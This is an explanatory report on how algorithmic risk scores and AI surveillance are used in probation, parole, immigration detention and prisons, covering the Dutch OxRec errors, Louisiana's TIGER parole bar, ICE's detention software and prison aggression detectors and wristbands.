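Officers' training discouraged them from doubting OxRec, which the inspectorate thought increased the risk of automation bias. Officers heard in an internal podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. They also heard that if they thought someone was medium risk but OxRec gave low, they could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of medium. In the simulation, the general score was off by more than that on average.

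Officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, and matched the service's reoffending tools as a whole in about 80%. This does not prove that officers copied the score, because they and the software both considered facts such as past offences. But officers saw the score immediately before giving their final judgement, and the inspectorate warned that this order could anchor their judgement to it. Cynthia Liem, a professor at Delft University quoted by DutchNews.nl (2026), said algorithms "make it very attractive not to think". Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, or that it let them think less and could decide a doubtful case. Others said they could certainly depart from it.

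The service received one outside warning, in 2020, when the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister said the score reflected social and economic status, but neither explained why a neighbourhood could not act as a proxy for ethnicity.

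The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Its standards allow a custodian to use them only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the predictions. The probation service had said that neighbourhood changed scores by only 0 to 2% on average, which makes that condition hard to meet. The inspectorate concluded that the ban on discrimination prohibits using OxRec in its current form. In five years the service had not measured whether the tool discriminated. To do so, it would have had to recalculate scores with and without the neighbourhood question, which might also have exposed the coding errors.

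### Repair and suspension

The inspectors told the service's directors about their first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate published its report. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times between the July briefing and the suspension.

The Ministry of Justice and Security's response to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), mentions several repairs but specifies only the swap. If the service left the six-month rule unchanged, short-term prisoners began to get the wrong formula in autumn 2025.

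A junior justice minister defended the delay in written answers to an opposition question, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026). She said the service needed time to agree new ways of working and could not responsibly have stopped sooner. That is hard to reconcile with the service's description of OxRec as a mere "mirror" for officers' own judgement. During the suspension, officers still assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire, and a colleague may check the result.

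The government wants to bring OxRec back after a full check of the software. The service is also investigating the questions about neighbourhood and income, and will remove them only if it finds that they discriminate without justification, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026). The minister accepted that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic. In mid-February 2026, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, listed the tool as "in development" and said that the service was repeating the Dutch validation. The government promised to send parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

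Members of parliament asked how many violent offenders had got out early because of the errors, and whether anyone had received a heavier punishment. The minister said she knew of nobody who had wrongly received a heavier punishment. That is weak reassurance, because she also said that the officers' judgement cannot be reconstructed, so nobody can now establish whether they would have given different advice without the errors.

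The inspectorate says the service could have used the data it has collected since 2018 to retrain OxRec, so the service presumably still has many of the officers' answers. It could run those answers through the correct formulas to identify people whose risk category was wrong because of the coding errors, and then tell them. This would not show what a judge would have decided, and it could not restore the missing information about severe mental illness.

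## How scores decide parole, prison security level and detention

A risk score affects people only when a law or an official ties it to a decision. A law can make the score decisive, or software can turn it into a recommendation that an official may override. An official can also consider it alongside a prisoner's conduct record and a warden's opinion. Louisiana has used the TIGER score both as one item in a parole file and as an automatic bar to parole, so two men with the same rating got very different treatment.

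| Arrangement | Who can depart from the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Nobody | TIGER since August 2024 |
| Recommendation | An officer, subject to a supervisor | ICE's Risk Classification Assessment |
| One item in a file | The board that hears the case | TIGER from 2018 to 2024 |

### Louisiana before and after August 2024

TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) grew out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), the university's own account of the project, says the developers used 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons. It puts TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool that TIGER replaced. It does not give the two error rates.

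From 2018 the parole board considered a prisoner's TIGER score along with other information. A low score could help a prisoner, and LSU law students used the scores to argue for their clients' release. A moderate score did not rule out parole. Alonzo Allen was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and had already had his parole revoked twice. At his hearing in 2021, the warden praised his work on his addictions, and a board member asked whether TIGER "might be wrong" about him. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole, according to ProPublica.

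Calvin Alexander had the same moderate rating as Allen and a similar criminal history. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his hearing was set for September 2024. Prison officials cancelled it after the new law took effect on 1 August. The board had considered information about Allen that TIGER did not use, but under the new law it could not consider the same kind of information about Alexander. Allen's success doesn't prove that TIGER misjudged him, because many people with a moderate rating never reoffend.

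About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, although some of them could not have applied for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to exclude people from parole automatically.

Most of TIGER's inputs are facts about a person's past, such as their crimes, work history, age at first arrest and whether they have a marijuana conviction. Past parole violations also strongly affect the score. Alexander once broke parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and those technical violations, linked to a 1994 drug conviction, still count against him. Nothing a prisoner does in custody to change can improve their TIGER score, whereas federal prisoners can lower their PATTERN scores by completing certain courses.

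### Using a treatment score to refuse parole

TIGER's designers intended prisons to use it to assign treatment and training. Inputs that a prisoner can't change do little harm there, because a man whose score is too high gets a course he didn't need. When the state uses the score to refuse parole, the same error can keep him in prison for years.

The two uses also call for different cut-offs. Let *C* be the harm of acting on someone who would not have reoffended, *M* the harm of failing to act on someone who would, and *p* the person's chance of reoffending. Acting causes less expected harm than not acting when (1 − *p*)*C* is smaller than *pM*, which means when

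*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If missing a future offender is nine times as bad as wasting a place on a course, the prison should offer the course to anyone with more than a 10% chance of reoffending. Someone who thinks needless imprisonment is as bad as a new offence would hold only people with more than a 50% chance. People will disagree about the weights, but few would treat an unnecessary course and unnecessary years in prison as equally harmful. A risk category that suits assigning courses can therefore be far too broad for refusing parole.

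A parole board also needs to know how serious any new offence would be. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told LSU that no one in the data whom Louisiana had released after a second-degree murder conviction returned to prison. Those people were probably a carefully chosen group, but a score based on returns to prison could still rate a man with a drug addiction as riskier than a man who has killed someone. That ranking is reasonable for allocating drug treatment but not enough for a parole decision.

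### Why legislators chose a rule, and what it did

State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, told a committee that unrealistic applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica found that the board was already hearing 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. Even if there had been a backlog, the board could have heard low-risk applicants first without excluding the rest. Governor Jeff Landry's reason was that early release insults victims and returns dangerous people to the streets.

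Far fewer people now get parole, but TIGER is only one of the causes. In the two years before Landry took office in January 2024, the board held 1,785 hearings and released 858 people, or 48% of applicants. In his first two years, according to ProPublica, it held 714 hearings and released 185, or 26%. At the earlier approval rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, so by this calculation the drop in hearings explains about three-quarters of the fall in releases. That share drops to about two-fifths if the calculation applies the lower approval rate first.

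TIGER's bar prevents hearings, so it cannot explain the lower approval rate. The board now has to vote unanimously, and Landry has appointed five of its seven members. The drop in hearings has causes besides TIGER. Applicants now need three years without a disciplinary offence instead of one, and the surge of applications that followed a 2017 law expanding eligibility had already ended. The state has also abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August 2024, but few of those people would have been eligible yet.

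The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score between 1 August and 13 December 2024, about 16 a month. At the old approval rate, those hearings would have led to about 34 releases, and at the new rate about 18. The number of cancelled hearings is the most direct measure of the score's effect, but it leaves out people who never got a hearing date because of their rating, so the full effect is larger.

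People who left Louisiana prisons on parole had a five-year reoffending rate of 22.2%, compared with 40.3% for people who served their full sentences. This suggests that the old board was fairly good at choosing whom to parole. Because of that selection, the gap doesn't prove that parole prevents crime.

Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the law might violate the American constitution's ban on increasing a punishment after the crime. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence and that prisoners can do nothing to lower their scores. The state could reply that parole was never guaranteed. Under Supreme Court precedent, a prisoner must show that a change to the parole rules creates a significant risk of more time in prison. Alexander already had a hearing date when the law changed, which would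 make the risk easier for him to show than for most prisoners.

### How ICE removed the recommendation to release

When ICE arrests someone it suspects of being in the country unlawfully, it can often choose whether to detain the person while the case continues. An officer answers dozens of questions in a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which estimates how likely the person is to abscond or endanger the public and recommends what to do. The officer can override the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

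In 2013 the program could recommend detention, release on bond, release without payment or referral to a supervisor. According to the plaintiffs' account in Hellerstein's 2020 federal court ruling, *Velesaca v. Wolf* (also known as *Velesaca v. Decker*), ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the recommendation to release without payment in mid-2017. The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, an earlier lawsuit over ICE's records, quotes a news report in which an ICE spokesman confirmed the 2017 change and noted that staff could still override the program.

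After the change, the program still identified some people as low risk, but it could only recommend detaining them or refer the decision to a supervisor. Between 6 June 2017 and September 2019, ICE's New York office handled 322 people whom the program rated low for both danger and flight risk. It detained 310 of them (96%) without bond. Before 6 June 2017, it had detained 53% of such people.

The table covers everyone whose case the New York office decided. The first two rows come from the evidence in Hellerstein's ruling, and the last row comes from Newsday's report on a later ruling.

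| Period | Released without bond | Offered bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 16% | 13% |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 1.6% | Under 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The plaintiffs said the New York office had adopted a secret policy of releasing almost nobody. ICE denied this and said officers considered each person individually. It pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved someone with a conviction or pending charges. Hellerstein replied that ICE had not shown that the kind of people it arrested changed abruptly in 2017. He found that the plaintiffs would probably prove the policy existed, and in March 2020 he barred the office from applying stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017.

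Even a temporary decision to detain someone could mean weeks in jail. ICE arrested Abraham Uzategui, a Peruvian man living in New York with his wife and daughters, on 18 February 2020. He first saw an immigration judge two weeks later, and the judge gave him until 9 April to prepare a bond application with a lawyer. By then he would have spent seven weeks in jail. The plaintiffs said immigration judges released about 40% of detainees on bond after a full hearing, which meant that many people waited in jail for a release ICE could have granted at the start.

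The software and the New York office's policy seem to have changed at about the same time, so the New York figures alone cannot show how much effect each had. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) isolated the software's effect by examining decisions around the sudden change in 2017. Removing the recommendation to release cut releases by about half, from around 10% of decisions to 5%. Officers still followed recommendations to detain almost as often as before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they chose release against the program's advice. The much steeper fall in New York suggests that the office's own policy also played a part. David Hausman had earlier analysed ICE's data for the plaintiffs, but ICE's spokesman also confirmed the change that the study measures.

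Kate Evans and Robert Koulish were the first researchers to obtain and publish the program's scoring method. In *Manipulating Risk* (2020), they argue that its recommendations followed policy preferences more than risk. As far as the evidence shows, the program did what ICE wanted. More accurate predictions of who would abscond would not have helped the 310 people, because ICE detained them even though the program rated them low risk.

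Eight months after the injunction, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, an ICE official testified that the agency had not changed its practices in response, and the New York office was still using the 2017 version of the program. The two sides settled in March 2022, though ICE still disputed the allegations, according to NYCLU's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022).

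ICE agreed to train its officers, record their reasons on a worksheet and report its decisions every quarter. It also promised not to adopt a blanket policy against release, but the agreement did not require a particular outcome in any individual case, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that the New York office "has not changed its policies or practices in any measurable way" since the settlement, Newsday reported. He ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day ICE fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

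### Michigan's new security levels

Michigan is testing a new way to assign prisoners to security levels. Its corrections department scheduled the pilot to begin at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. A prisoner's level determines how freely he can move and how closely staff watch him. People at lower levels may also have more access to job training and higher education, according to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. A man whose level is too high could therefore miss courses that would help him at a parole hearing.

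The department developed the system with Recidiviz, a nonprofit that supplies software to criminal justice agencies in 19 states. Recidiviz says the system follows fixed rules and doesn't use AI to classify anyone (Knutsson, 2026, *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*). On its website, Recidiviz says it uses AI for other work, such as writing code and matching people with jobs and services. The distinction may not matter much to a prisoner, because PATTERN also adds up points by fixed rules, and it affects how long people spend in prison.

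Michigan expects the new system to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out that the announcement doesn't explain how that figure was calculated. The effect on prisoners would depend on whether it means that the system identifies 30% more of the people who go on to commit assaults, raises 30% fewer false alarms, or scores 30% higher on some overall measure of accuracy.

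Even a real improvement could leave most high ratings wrong. CBS News (2026) reports that Michigan recorded 355 assaults on prison staff and 527 on prisoners in 2025, or about 2.8 for every 100 prisoners. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 prisoners will commit an assault, and that the old system gives a high rating to 150 of them and to 970 of the other 9,700. Suppose the new system gives a high rating to 195 of the 300, 30% more, and still to 970 of the others. The share of high ratings that are correct then rises only from 13% to 17%.

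The system's accuracy may also be hard to measure in the pilot. If staff move a man to a higher security level and he assaults nobody, the system may have overestimated his risk, or the tighter supervision may have stopped him. Comparing similar prisons with and without the new system would show whether violence fell, but not which explanation is right for any one prisoner.

The new system will use continuously updated data instead of information that staff collect at set intervals. Good conduct could lower a prisoner's security level sooner, but a false misconduct report could also raise it sooner. His protection against such a mistake would depend on staff being able to override the classification, and Cartwright notes that Michigan has not said whether they can. Michigan also has not disclosed what information the system uses or how it will check for bias. Without these details, outsiders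 cannot tell whether staff must follow the score, treat it as a recommendation or weigh it with other information.

### How officials respond to scores

Officials often agree with a score, as Dutch probation officers did in about 80% of cases, but they might have reached the same conclusions without it. The Intercept (2020) reports that ICE's New York office had departed from its program's recommendations less than 1% of the time since 2017. This may not be automation bias, because an office that wanted to detain nearly everyone had no reason to depart from a program that never recommended release.

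To measure how score-based recommendations influence officials, researchers must compare similar cases with and without them. The economist Alex Albright did this in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail or give a reason for not doing so. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40%. Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. ICE officers lost that protection in 2017.

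In earlier research on the same Kentucky law, Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate rating. A custodian that checks only its software for racial bias would miss this disparity.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia introduced to help judges keep the lowest-risk quarter of people convicted of non-violent offences out of prison. They compared sentences before and after the state adopted it and found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they found no clear fall in reoffending. One reason was that judges often treated young defendants leniently even though youth raised their scores. The judges may have understood the risk and still thought that a 19-year-old deserved less punishment.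 Someone who counts every such override as a mistake assumes that preventing crime is the only purpose of a sentence.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, noticed extreme ones, and rarely changed a decision to match a score. The study used word-for-word transcripts of their discussions about whether to intervene in families. Transcripts are better evidence than interviews because they record what people said at the time, although a score could influence someone who never mentions it.

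*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, found a similar pattern but a larger effect for the highest-risk children. When supervisors could see a risk score, they placed more of these children in foster care and arranged more services for them, but changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities had widened. Rittenhouse (2026) found that a similar tool in Allegheny County reduced the gap between Black and white children in decisions to investigate and to remove a child from home. Scores can evidently improve decisions when officials remain free to ignore them.

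These results apply only partly to custody. Child welfare workers can be blamed both for leaving a child in danger and for breaking up a family needlessly, so they have reason to question high and low scores alike. Parole boards are criticized mainly for releases that go wrong. ProPublica reported that some Louisiana board members refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score even before the law required it.

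Overrides can also make a tool harsher. *The Human Factor* (2021) compared how often ICE officers disagreed with low-risk and high-risk ratings, and treated the gap as a measure of bias towards punishment. The gap varied with the political context, and officers' disagreements influenced later, more punitive versions of the scoring rules. Suppose officers override 60 of every 100 recommendations to release but only 5 of every 100 to detain. A designer who treats each override as the tool's mistake will make it recommend release less often. Overrides will then fall and the tool will look more accurate, even if nobody checked whether the 60 people would have absconded.

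## Cameras, microphones and behaviour prediction inside prisons

Stillwater prison in Minnesota had more than 700 cameras for about 1,700 prisoners before an upgrade in 2018 (Peterson, Shukla and colleagues, *Optimizing Video Surveillance in Correctional Settings*, 2024). No shift of officers can watch that many feeds. Vendors now sell software that continuously analyses data from cameras, microphones and wristbands and alerts staff when it detects a possible problem.

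### From a sensor to an officer

In a hypothetical prison, a man lies down on the floor of his cell. Software detects him in the camera image and estimates his posture. If he stays there for two minutes, a rule labels the event abnormal and an alert appears on an officer's monitor. The man may have collapsed, or he may be cooling himself on the concrete. The officer can check the image, call out to him or go to the cell. If the light is too poor for the software to detect him, a collapse produces no alert.

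Microphones work in a similar way. The aggression detector sold by Louroe Electronics, a Californian company, runs software from the Dutch firm Sound Intelligence. *Methodology*, Kao and Gillum's companion to a 2019 ProPublica investigation, explains that the software divides sound into short frames, dozens per second, and gives each a score from 0 to 1 for aggression. The score doesn't depend on words or volume. If the score stays above a threshold for long enough, the device raises an alarm.

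Health wristbands use the simplest method. 4Sight Labs says its OverWatch band alerts staff when someone's readings "move outside set ranges". Choosing the range is hard because a slow pulse can be normal in a fit young man but dangerous in someone withdrawing from alcohol.

### What counts as abnormal or aggressive

Some developers write rules for when to issue an alert instead of using deep learning, which needs many examples. Serious incidents are rare, and OpenGov Asia reports that the firm behind Hong Kong's prison cameras turned to rules because it lacked data on self-harm and fighting. Staff can read a rule and see why it produced an alert, but somebody has to anticipate each dangerous act and describe it by posture and movement. Correctional News' *Video Surveillance Analytics for Corrections… Why Not?* (2023) suggests alerting guards to a sustained crouch, because the person could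 be preparing to fight. Someone with stomach cramps might crouch too, and a loosely written rule could flag people who kneel to pray.

Other developers train a model on examples that people have labelled, so its output reflects the labellers' judgements. When ProPublica asked why Sound Intelligence's detector did not respond to some high-pitched shrieks, the company said they might resemble babies' cries, which it had labelled as non-aggressive. That label makes sense in a hospital, but Louroe's devices use the same type of algorithm in prisons, where a shriek is much more likely to come from an adult.

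A model can also learn what usually happens and flag departures from it. icetana AI's *AI-Enhanced Video Surveillance for Correctional Facilities* advertises software that learns what is normal for each camera and time of day, without anyone having to set rules. But unusual events are often harmless, so such software might flag a fire drill. It might also miss a group that beats someone in the same corner every evening, because it could learn to treat the beatings as normal.

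### Systems in use, on trial and for sale

| Place or product | System | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tai Tam Gap, Hong Kong | Camera analytics | In use; the prison opened in May 2021 |
| Sharjah, United Arab Emirates | Emotion and gait analysis | In use, according to officials |
| England and Wales | Violence prediction from prison records | In use nationally |
| Philadelphia | Health wristbands | In use since April 2025 |
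| Ashland County, Ohio | Health wristbands | In use by June 2026 |
| San Diego | Health wristbands | Ten-person pilot announced in 2022 |
| Moose Lake, Minnesota | Aggression detector | Trial in one unit, not expanded |
| Albuquerque | Health wristbands | Jail cancelled its contract in 2024 |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | Health wearables | Sheriff wanted to buy them in 2025, according to The Marshall Project |
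| A county in Texas | AI cameras | Under consideration in July 2026 |
| LEO Technologies' Verus Vision AI | Camera analytics | Launched in 2026, no named customer |

Verus Vision AI is the most ambitious product in the table. According to Biometric Update, LEO says the software works with a prison's existing cameras and detects fights, falls, crowds and people who isolate themselves. It identifies people by face and gait, and LEO's wider platform can combine the results with incident reports and phone calls, including voice matches. The company says staff review the findings and the software only makes recommendations.

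Some of these functions are easy to check, such as automated counts, which an officer can test by counting people. Prisons count everyone between five and 11 times a day, and LEO projects that automation could save 37.6 million of the 62.7 million staff hours that American institutions spend each year on counting and monitoring. The product also flags staff and prisoners who are together in unauthorised places, which could protect prisoners from sexual abuse.

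LEO's maps of who spends time with whom are much harder to check. A man who plays cards with a gang member every day may be a recruit or may only be there for the game. If the software links him to the gang and nothing happens, staff can conclude that he was careful, so the link may never be removed from his file.

Other American plans are less advanced. A Texas county is still exploring the use of AI cameras to monitor people in its jail, according to ABC News' *Texas county explores AI-powered cameras to monitor jail inmates, improve emergency response* (2026). In Chicago, the Coalition to End Money Bond's *REJECT BRIEFCAM AI SURVEILLANCE IN COOK COUNTY JAIL* (2026) opposes a video analysis product called BriefCam and says nine people held in the jail died in 2025.

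Delinia Lewis, an associate warden at a women's prison in California, told The Marshall Project she hopes that within ten years robots will deliver medicine and meals and search packages. She is setting up a business to make such robots. She also says the state's budget crisis makes advanced AI hard to buy.

*Join Hands to Build Hong Kong's First Smart Prison*, from Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), describes a trial in four dormitories at Pik Uk Prison, followed by camera analytics at Tai Tam Gap. According to The Standard's *First smart prison at Tai tam*, the plans there combined cameras with wristbands that record heart rate and location, to detect self-harm, fights and entry into prohibited areas. A reader's letter in the South China Morning Post put the cost at HK$36.68 million (US$4.7 million) and objected to cameras in restrooms. EMSD helped run the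 many prison trials it calls successful, so its claims should be treated with caution, as should official claims about the prisoner "knowledge graph" in Fujian, in mainland China.

### Two tests of an aggression detector

Louroe's detector was in use at more than 100 American sites in 2019, according to a ProPublica story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. ProPublica bought one and recorded 40 students at two high schools. During about two hours of group games, with no real or acted aggression, the detector produced 565 false alarms, roughly one every 13 seconds. Cheering, laughter and loud discussion set it off.

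The students also took part in pairs, and some of them acted out anger and fear. The table gives the results from these sessions.

| Sound | Clips | Set off the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scream or shout that listeners judged aggressive | 65 | 46% |
| Other scream or shout | 50 | 34% |
| Cough | 11 | 36% |
| Laughter | 54 | 30% |
| Singing | 16 | 19% |

The detector missed more than half of the aggressive screams and shouts and reacted to about a third of the non-aggressive ones. If one scream in ten were aggressive, an alarm would raise the chance that a scream was aggressive from 10% to only about 13%. A less sensitive setting would cause fewer false alarms but miss more aggressive screams, and the model would still associate the same kinds of sound with aggression.

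Kao and Gillum present the test as a first exploration. The teenage students acted their screams, and nobody tested the device in a prison. Sound Intelligence accepted that the detector was imperfect but said it was a valuable early warning system when properly calibrated.

Peterson and colleagues at the Urban Institute, an American think tank, tested an aggression detector in the prison at Moose Lake. It monitored sound in bathrooms and showers, where privacy rules limit cameras. At first, sneezes and the public address system set it off. After staff adjusted it, the researchers examined all 184 alerts from late February to July 2019. None came from a fight; more than 97% came from loud conversation or other harmless sounds, and the rest had no audible cause.

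The study is better evidence of false alarms than of missed fights. Staff said fights had moved from the bathrooms to janitors' closets, so the detector may have had few fights to detect. The alerts covered part of the camera display, making it harder for officers to follow the people involved. The prison decided not to extend the system.

Ordinary cameras did better in the same study. After Moose Lake put new ones in blind spots, more misconduct cases ended in a guilty finding, but evidence that misconduct fell was limited. No one appears to have independently tested newer camera analytics in a prison since then, so buyers of products such as Vision AI have to rely on the vendor's account.

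### Predicting violence in England and Wales

Prison violence is a serious problem for prisoners and staff. Shipley, in *Can AI prevent prison violence?*, cites more than 30,000 assaults in prisons in the year to March 2025, up 9%. In the United States, Cartwright reports figures from Michigan showing that assaults between prisoners rose 54% from 2019 to 2024. The state planned to start piloting its own violence predictions in December 2026.

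The British government's "violence predictor" uses records rather than live cameras. *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, by His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service, lists the inputs as a prisoner's age, time in custody and history of assaults in custody, including how recent and frequent they were. The output is an expected number of violent incidents over the next year. An estimate of 2 means people of similar age and history averaged two incidents, though some had none and others had several.

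The model, called an explainable boosting machine, learns a separate contribution for each input and adds them up. Staff can see how much of an estimate comes from age and how much from past behaviour. For a 19-year-old with no record in custody, nearly all of the estimate must come from age. HMPPS marks estimates for new arrivals as less reliable, but still lists assessing new arrivals among the tool's uses. It trained the model only on people who were in custody for at least 95% of the following year, which excludes many short stays.

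HMPPS describes the outcome the tool predicts both as violence that prisoners are "involved in" and as violence they "perpetrate". It doesn't explain how the tool treats a prisoner who fought back against an attacker. If staff record them both as assailants, both men's estimates will rise. Shipley says the data prison staff provide is often of very low quality.

HMPPS tested the model on about 45,000 people in one set of records and 29,000 in another. It says the model predicts significantly better than a prisoner's past assault rate does, but its description gives no AUC or error rates. It also reports a thorough bias evaluation. The Prison Reform Trust's *response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights’ inquiry* (2025) objects that readers have to accept this without seeing the analysis.

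The estimate matters most when prisons assign security categories. It is one input to a tool that recommends a category to the official who decides. Staff used the tool for about 50,000 initial decisions and 83,000 reviews in the year to November 2024. Black, Asian, minority ethnic and Muslim men are overrepresented in the higher categories, and the Prison Reform Trust asks whether this is partly because of intelligence about them that they cannot effectively challenge. Making the estimator fair would not correct any biased intelligence that enters the decision separately.

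HMPPS says the estimates help staff choose prisoners for support, and that nobody takes a punitive decision based on an estimate alone. In July 2025 the Ministry of Justice announced that AI predictions would inform decisions to put "dangerous prisoners under tighter supervision". Tighter supervision requires more certainty than support does, just as refusing parole requires more than assigning a course. It can also distort the records, as heavier policing does, because officers who watch a prisoner more closely will record more of his scuffles, which raises his next estimate.

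### Detecting medical emergencies and suicide attempts

Someone who collapses alone in a cell wants help quickly, and the jail wants to prevent a death and avoid a lawsuit. Nearly 4,000 people died in American jails over four years, according to an incomplete federal database cited in KUAF's *Can a biometric bracelet keep people from dying in jail?* (2025). The Alameda County Sheriff's Office listed reduced liability among its reasons for wanting 100 biometric bracelets, and Ashland County's sheriff said one death could "break the county".

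Staff typically check people on suicide watch every 15 minutes, which leaves ample time for an attempt, according to the National Institute of Justice. Continuous monitoring could alert staff sooner. The institute's *Suicide watch technologies could improve monitoring, reduce staff time* describes a radar unit on the cell wall that measures the small body movements caused by breathing and heartbeat, and sounds an alarm if they change suspiciously. The person wears no device that they could damage.

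Wristbands are spreading faster. 4Sight's chief executive said in September 2025 that 61 local jurisdictions were using OverWatch or training to use it. By June 2026 the company put the figure at about 75 institutions, according to WYSU's *Why jail officials believe a biometric bracelet could save lives* (2026). Jails often choose wearers by medical risk. Flagler County, Florida, considers signs of drug withdrawal, a complicated medical history and an elevated risk of suicide, among other criteria, according to Flagler County Buzz. San Diego planned its pilot after a state audit found that its jails had the highest death rate among California's largest counties, the Los Angeles Times reported.

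The evidence that the bands save lives is encouraging but anecdotal. Three days after Ashland County's jail began using the system, a band detected a low heart rate in a man withdrawing from alcohol, and he went to intensive care. A nurse said staff would have caught the problem anyway, but the alarm made them check sooner. Philadelphia's jails credit the bands with alerting staff to two life-threatening emergencies, one of them a woman's serious neck infection.

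The bands are unlikely to explain most of the drop in deaths in Philadelphia's jails in 2025. The jails had averaged 11 deaths a year, or about eight by mid-September, but only two people had died by then in 2025. Even if both people in the reported emergencies would have died without the bands, that would account for only two of the six fewer deaths. The jail population had also fallen to a 33-year low, the city had hired more guards, and a judge had ordered it to spend $25 million on improvements. A better test would be to introduce the bands in some units before others and compare how quickly staff reached people in trouble.

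False alarms are common in Philadelphia, and one wearer triggered one by rolling over during a reporter's visit. If each of the 137 people then wearing a band set off one false alarm a week, and each alarm took five minutes to check, staff would have spent about 240 hours on false alarms between April and mid-September, or 120 for each real emergency. Many people would accept that much staff time to save a life. The trade-off is much better than the Moose Lake detector's, provided that staff respond by checking on the person and don't treat the alarm as misconduct.

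A missed emergency is more serious than a false alarm. During the same visit, a nurse simulated a crisis by banging a band against her hand and then a wall, and no alarm sounded. 4Sight's chief executive said staff had tested the band that way earlier and cleared the alert, so it had learned not to respond to that kind of movement. If he is right, clearing a false alarm can make a band less sensitive to a later seizure. A jail would need to know how long this effect lasts and whether the band resets for the next wearer.

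Philadelphia also removes the bands after five days, when officials say the medical risk is lower, but people die later in their stay too. And a wristband can't detect that someone is planning suicide, because it measures physical changes, which may begin only once an attempt is under way.

### Alerts in an understaffed jail

An alert saves time only if somebody can respond. *Wristwatched*, by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that the places buying these systems are typically the most understaffed and overcrowded. Philadelphia was still short of guards in 2025. Noah Barth, who monitors prisons for the Pennsylvania Prison Society, said most people his group talked to there waited more than a week for medical care. A wristband might bring a nurse to a man whose heart is failing without getting him treatment for the infection straining it.

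If one officer covers a unit alone at night and each alarm takes six minutes to check, two alarms an hour keep the officer busy for 12 minutes, so an emergency has a one-in-five chance of beginning during another check. With eight alarms an hour, the chance is four in five. A custodian could add staff or narrow the conditions that trigger an alarm. Narrower conditions would make the workload manageable but miss more people.

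Vendors and officials also promote monitoring as a way to manage with fewer staff. The National Institute of Justice lists a smaller suicide-watch staff among the possible benefits, and LEO markets its cameras as a response to staff shortages. Prisoners may benefit if officers who no longer have to watch screens are moved into the housing units, but if a jail cuts its night shift, help may arrive later even when alarms come sooner. Jails could measure this by recording how long staff take to reach the cell after each alert.

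### Consent and health data

Philadelphia lets people refuse the wristband, but Erikson Barrios, who was wearing one, didn't see it as a choice. "In jail, it's not a question if you want it or not," he told the radio programme *Here & Now*. In Ashland County, anyone a nurse considers at risk must either wear one or stay in certain parts of the jail. George Beckett, who has a seizure disorder, found Philadelphia's band uncomfortable but welcomed it because it meant staff would check on him. His reason is a good one, but jail officials were watching the interview, which makes his approval weaker evidence.

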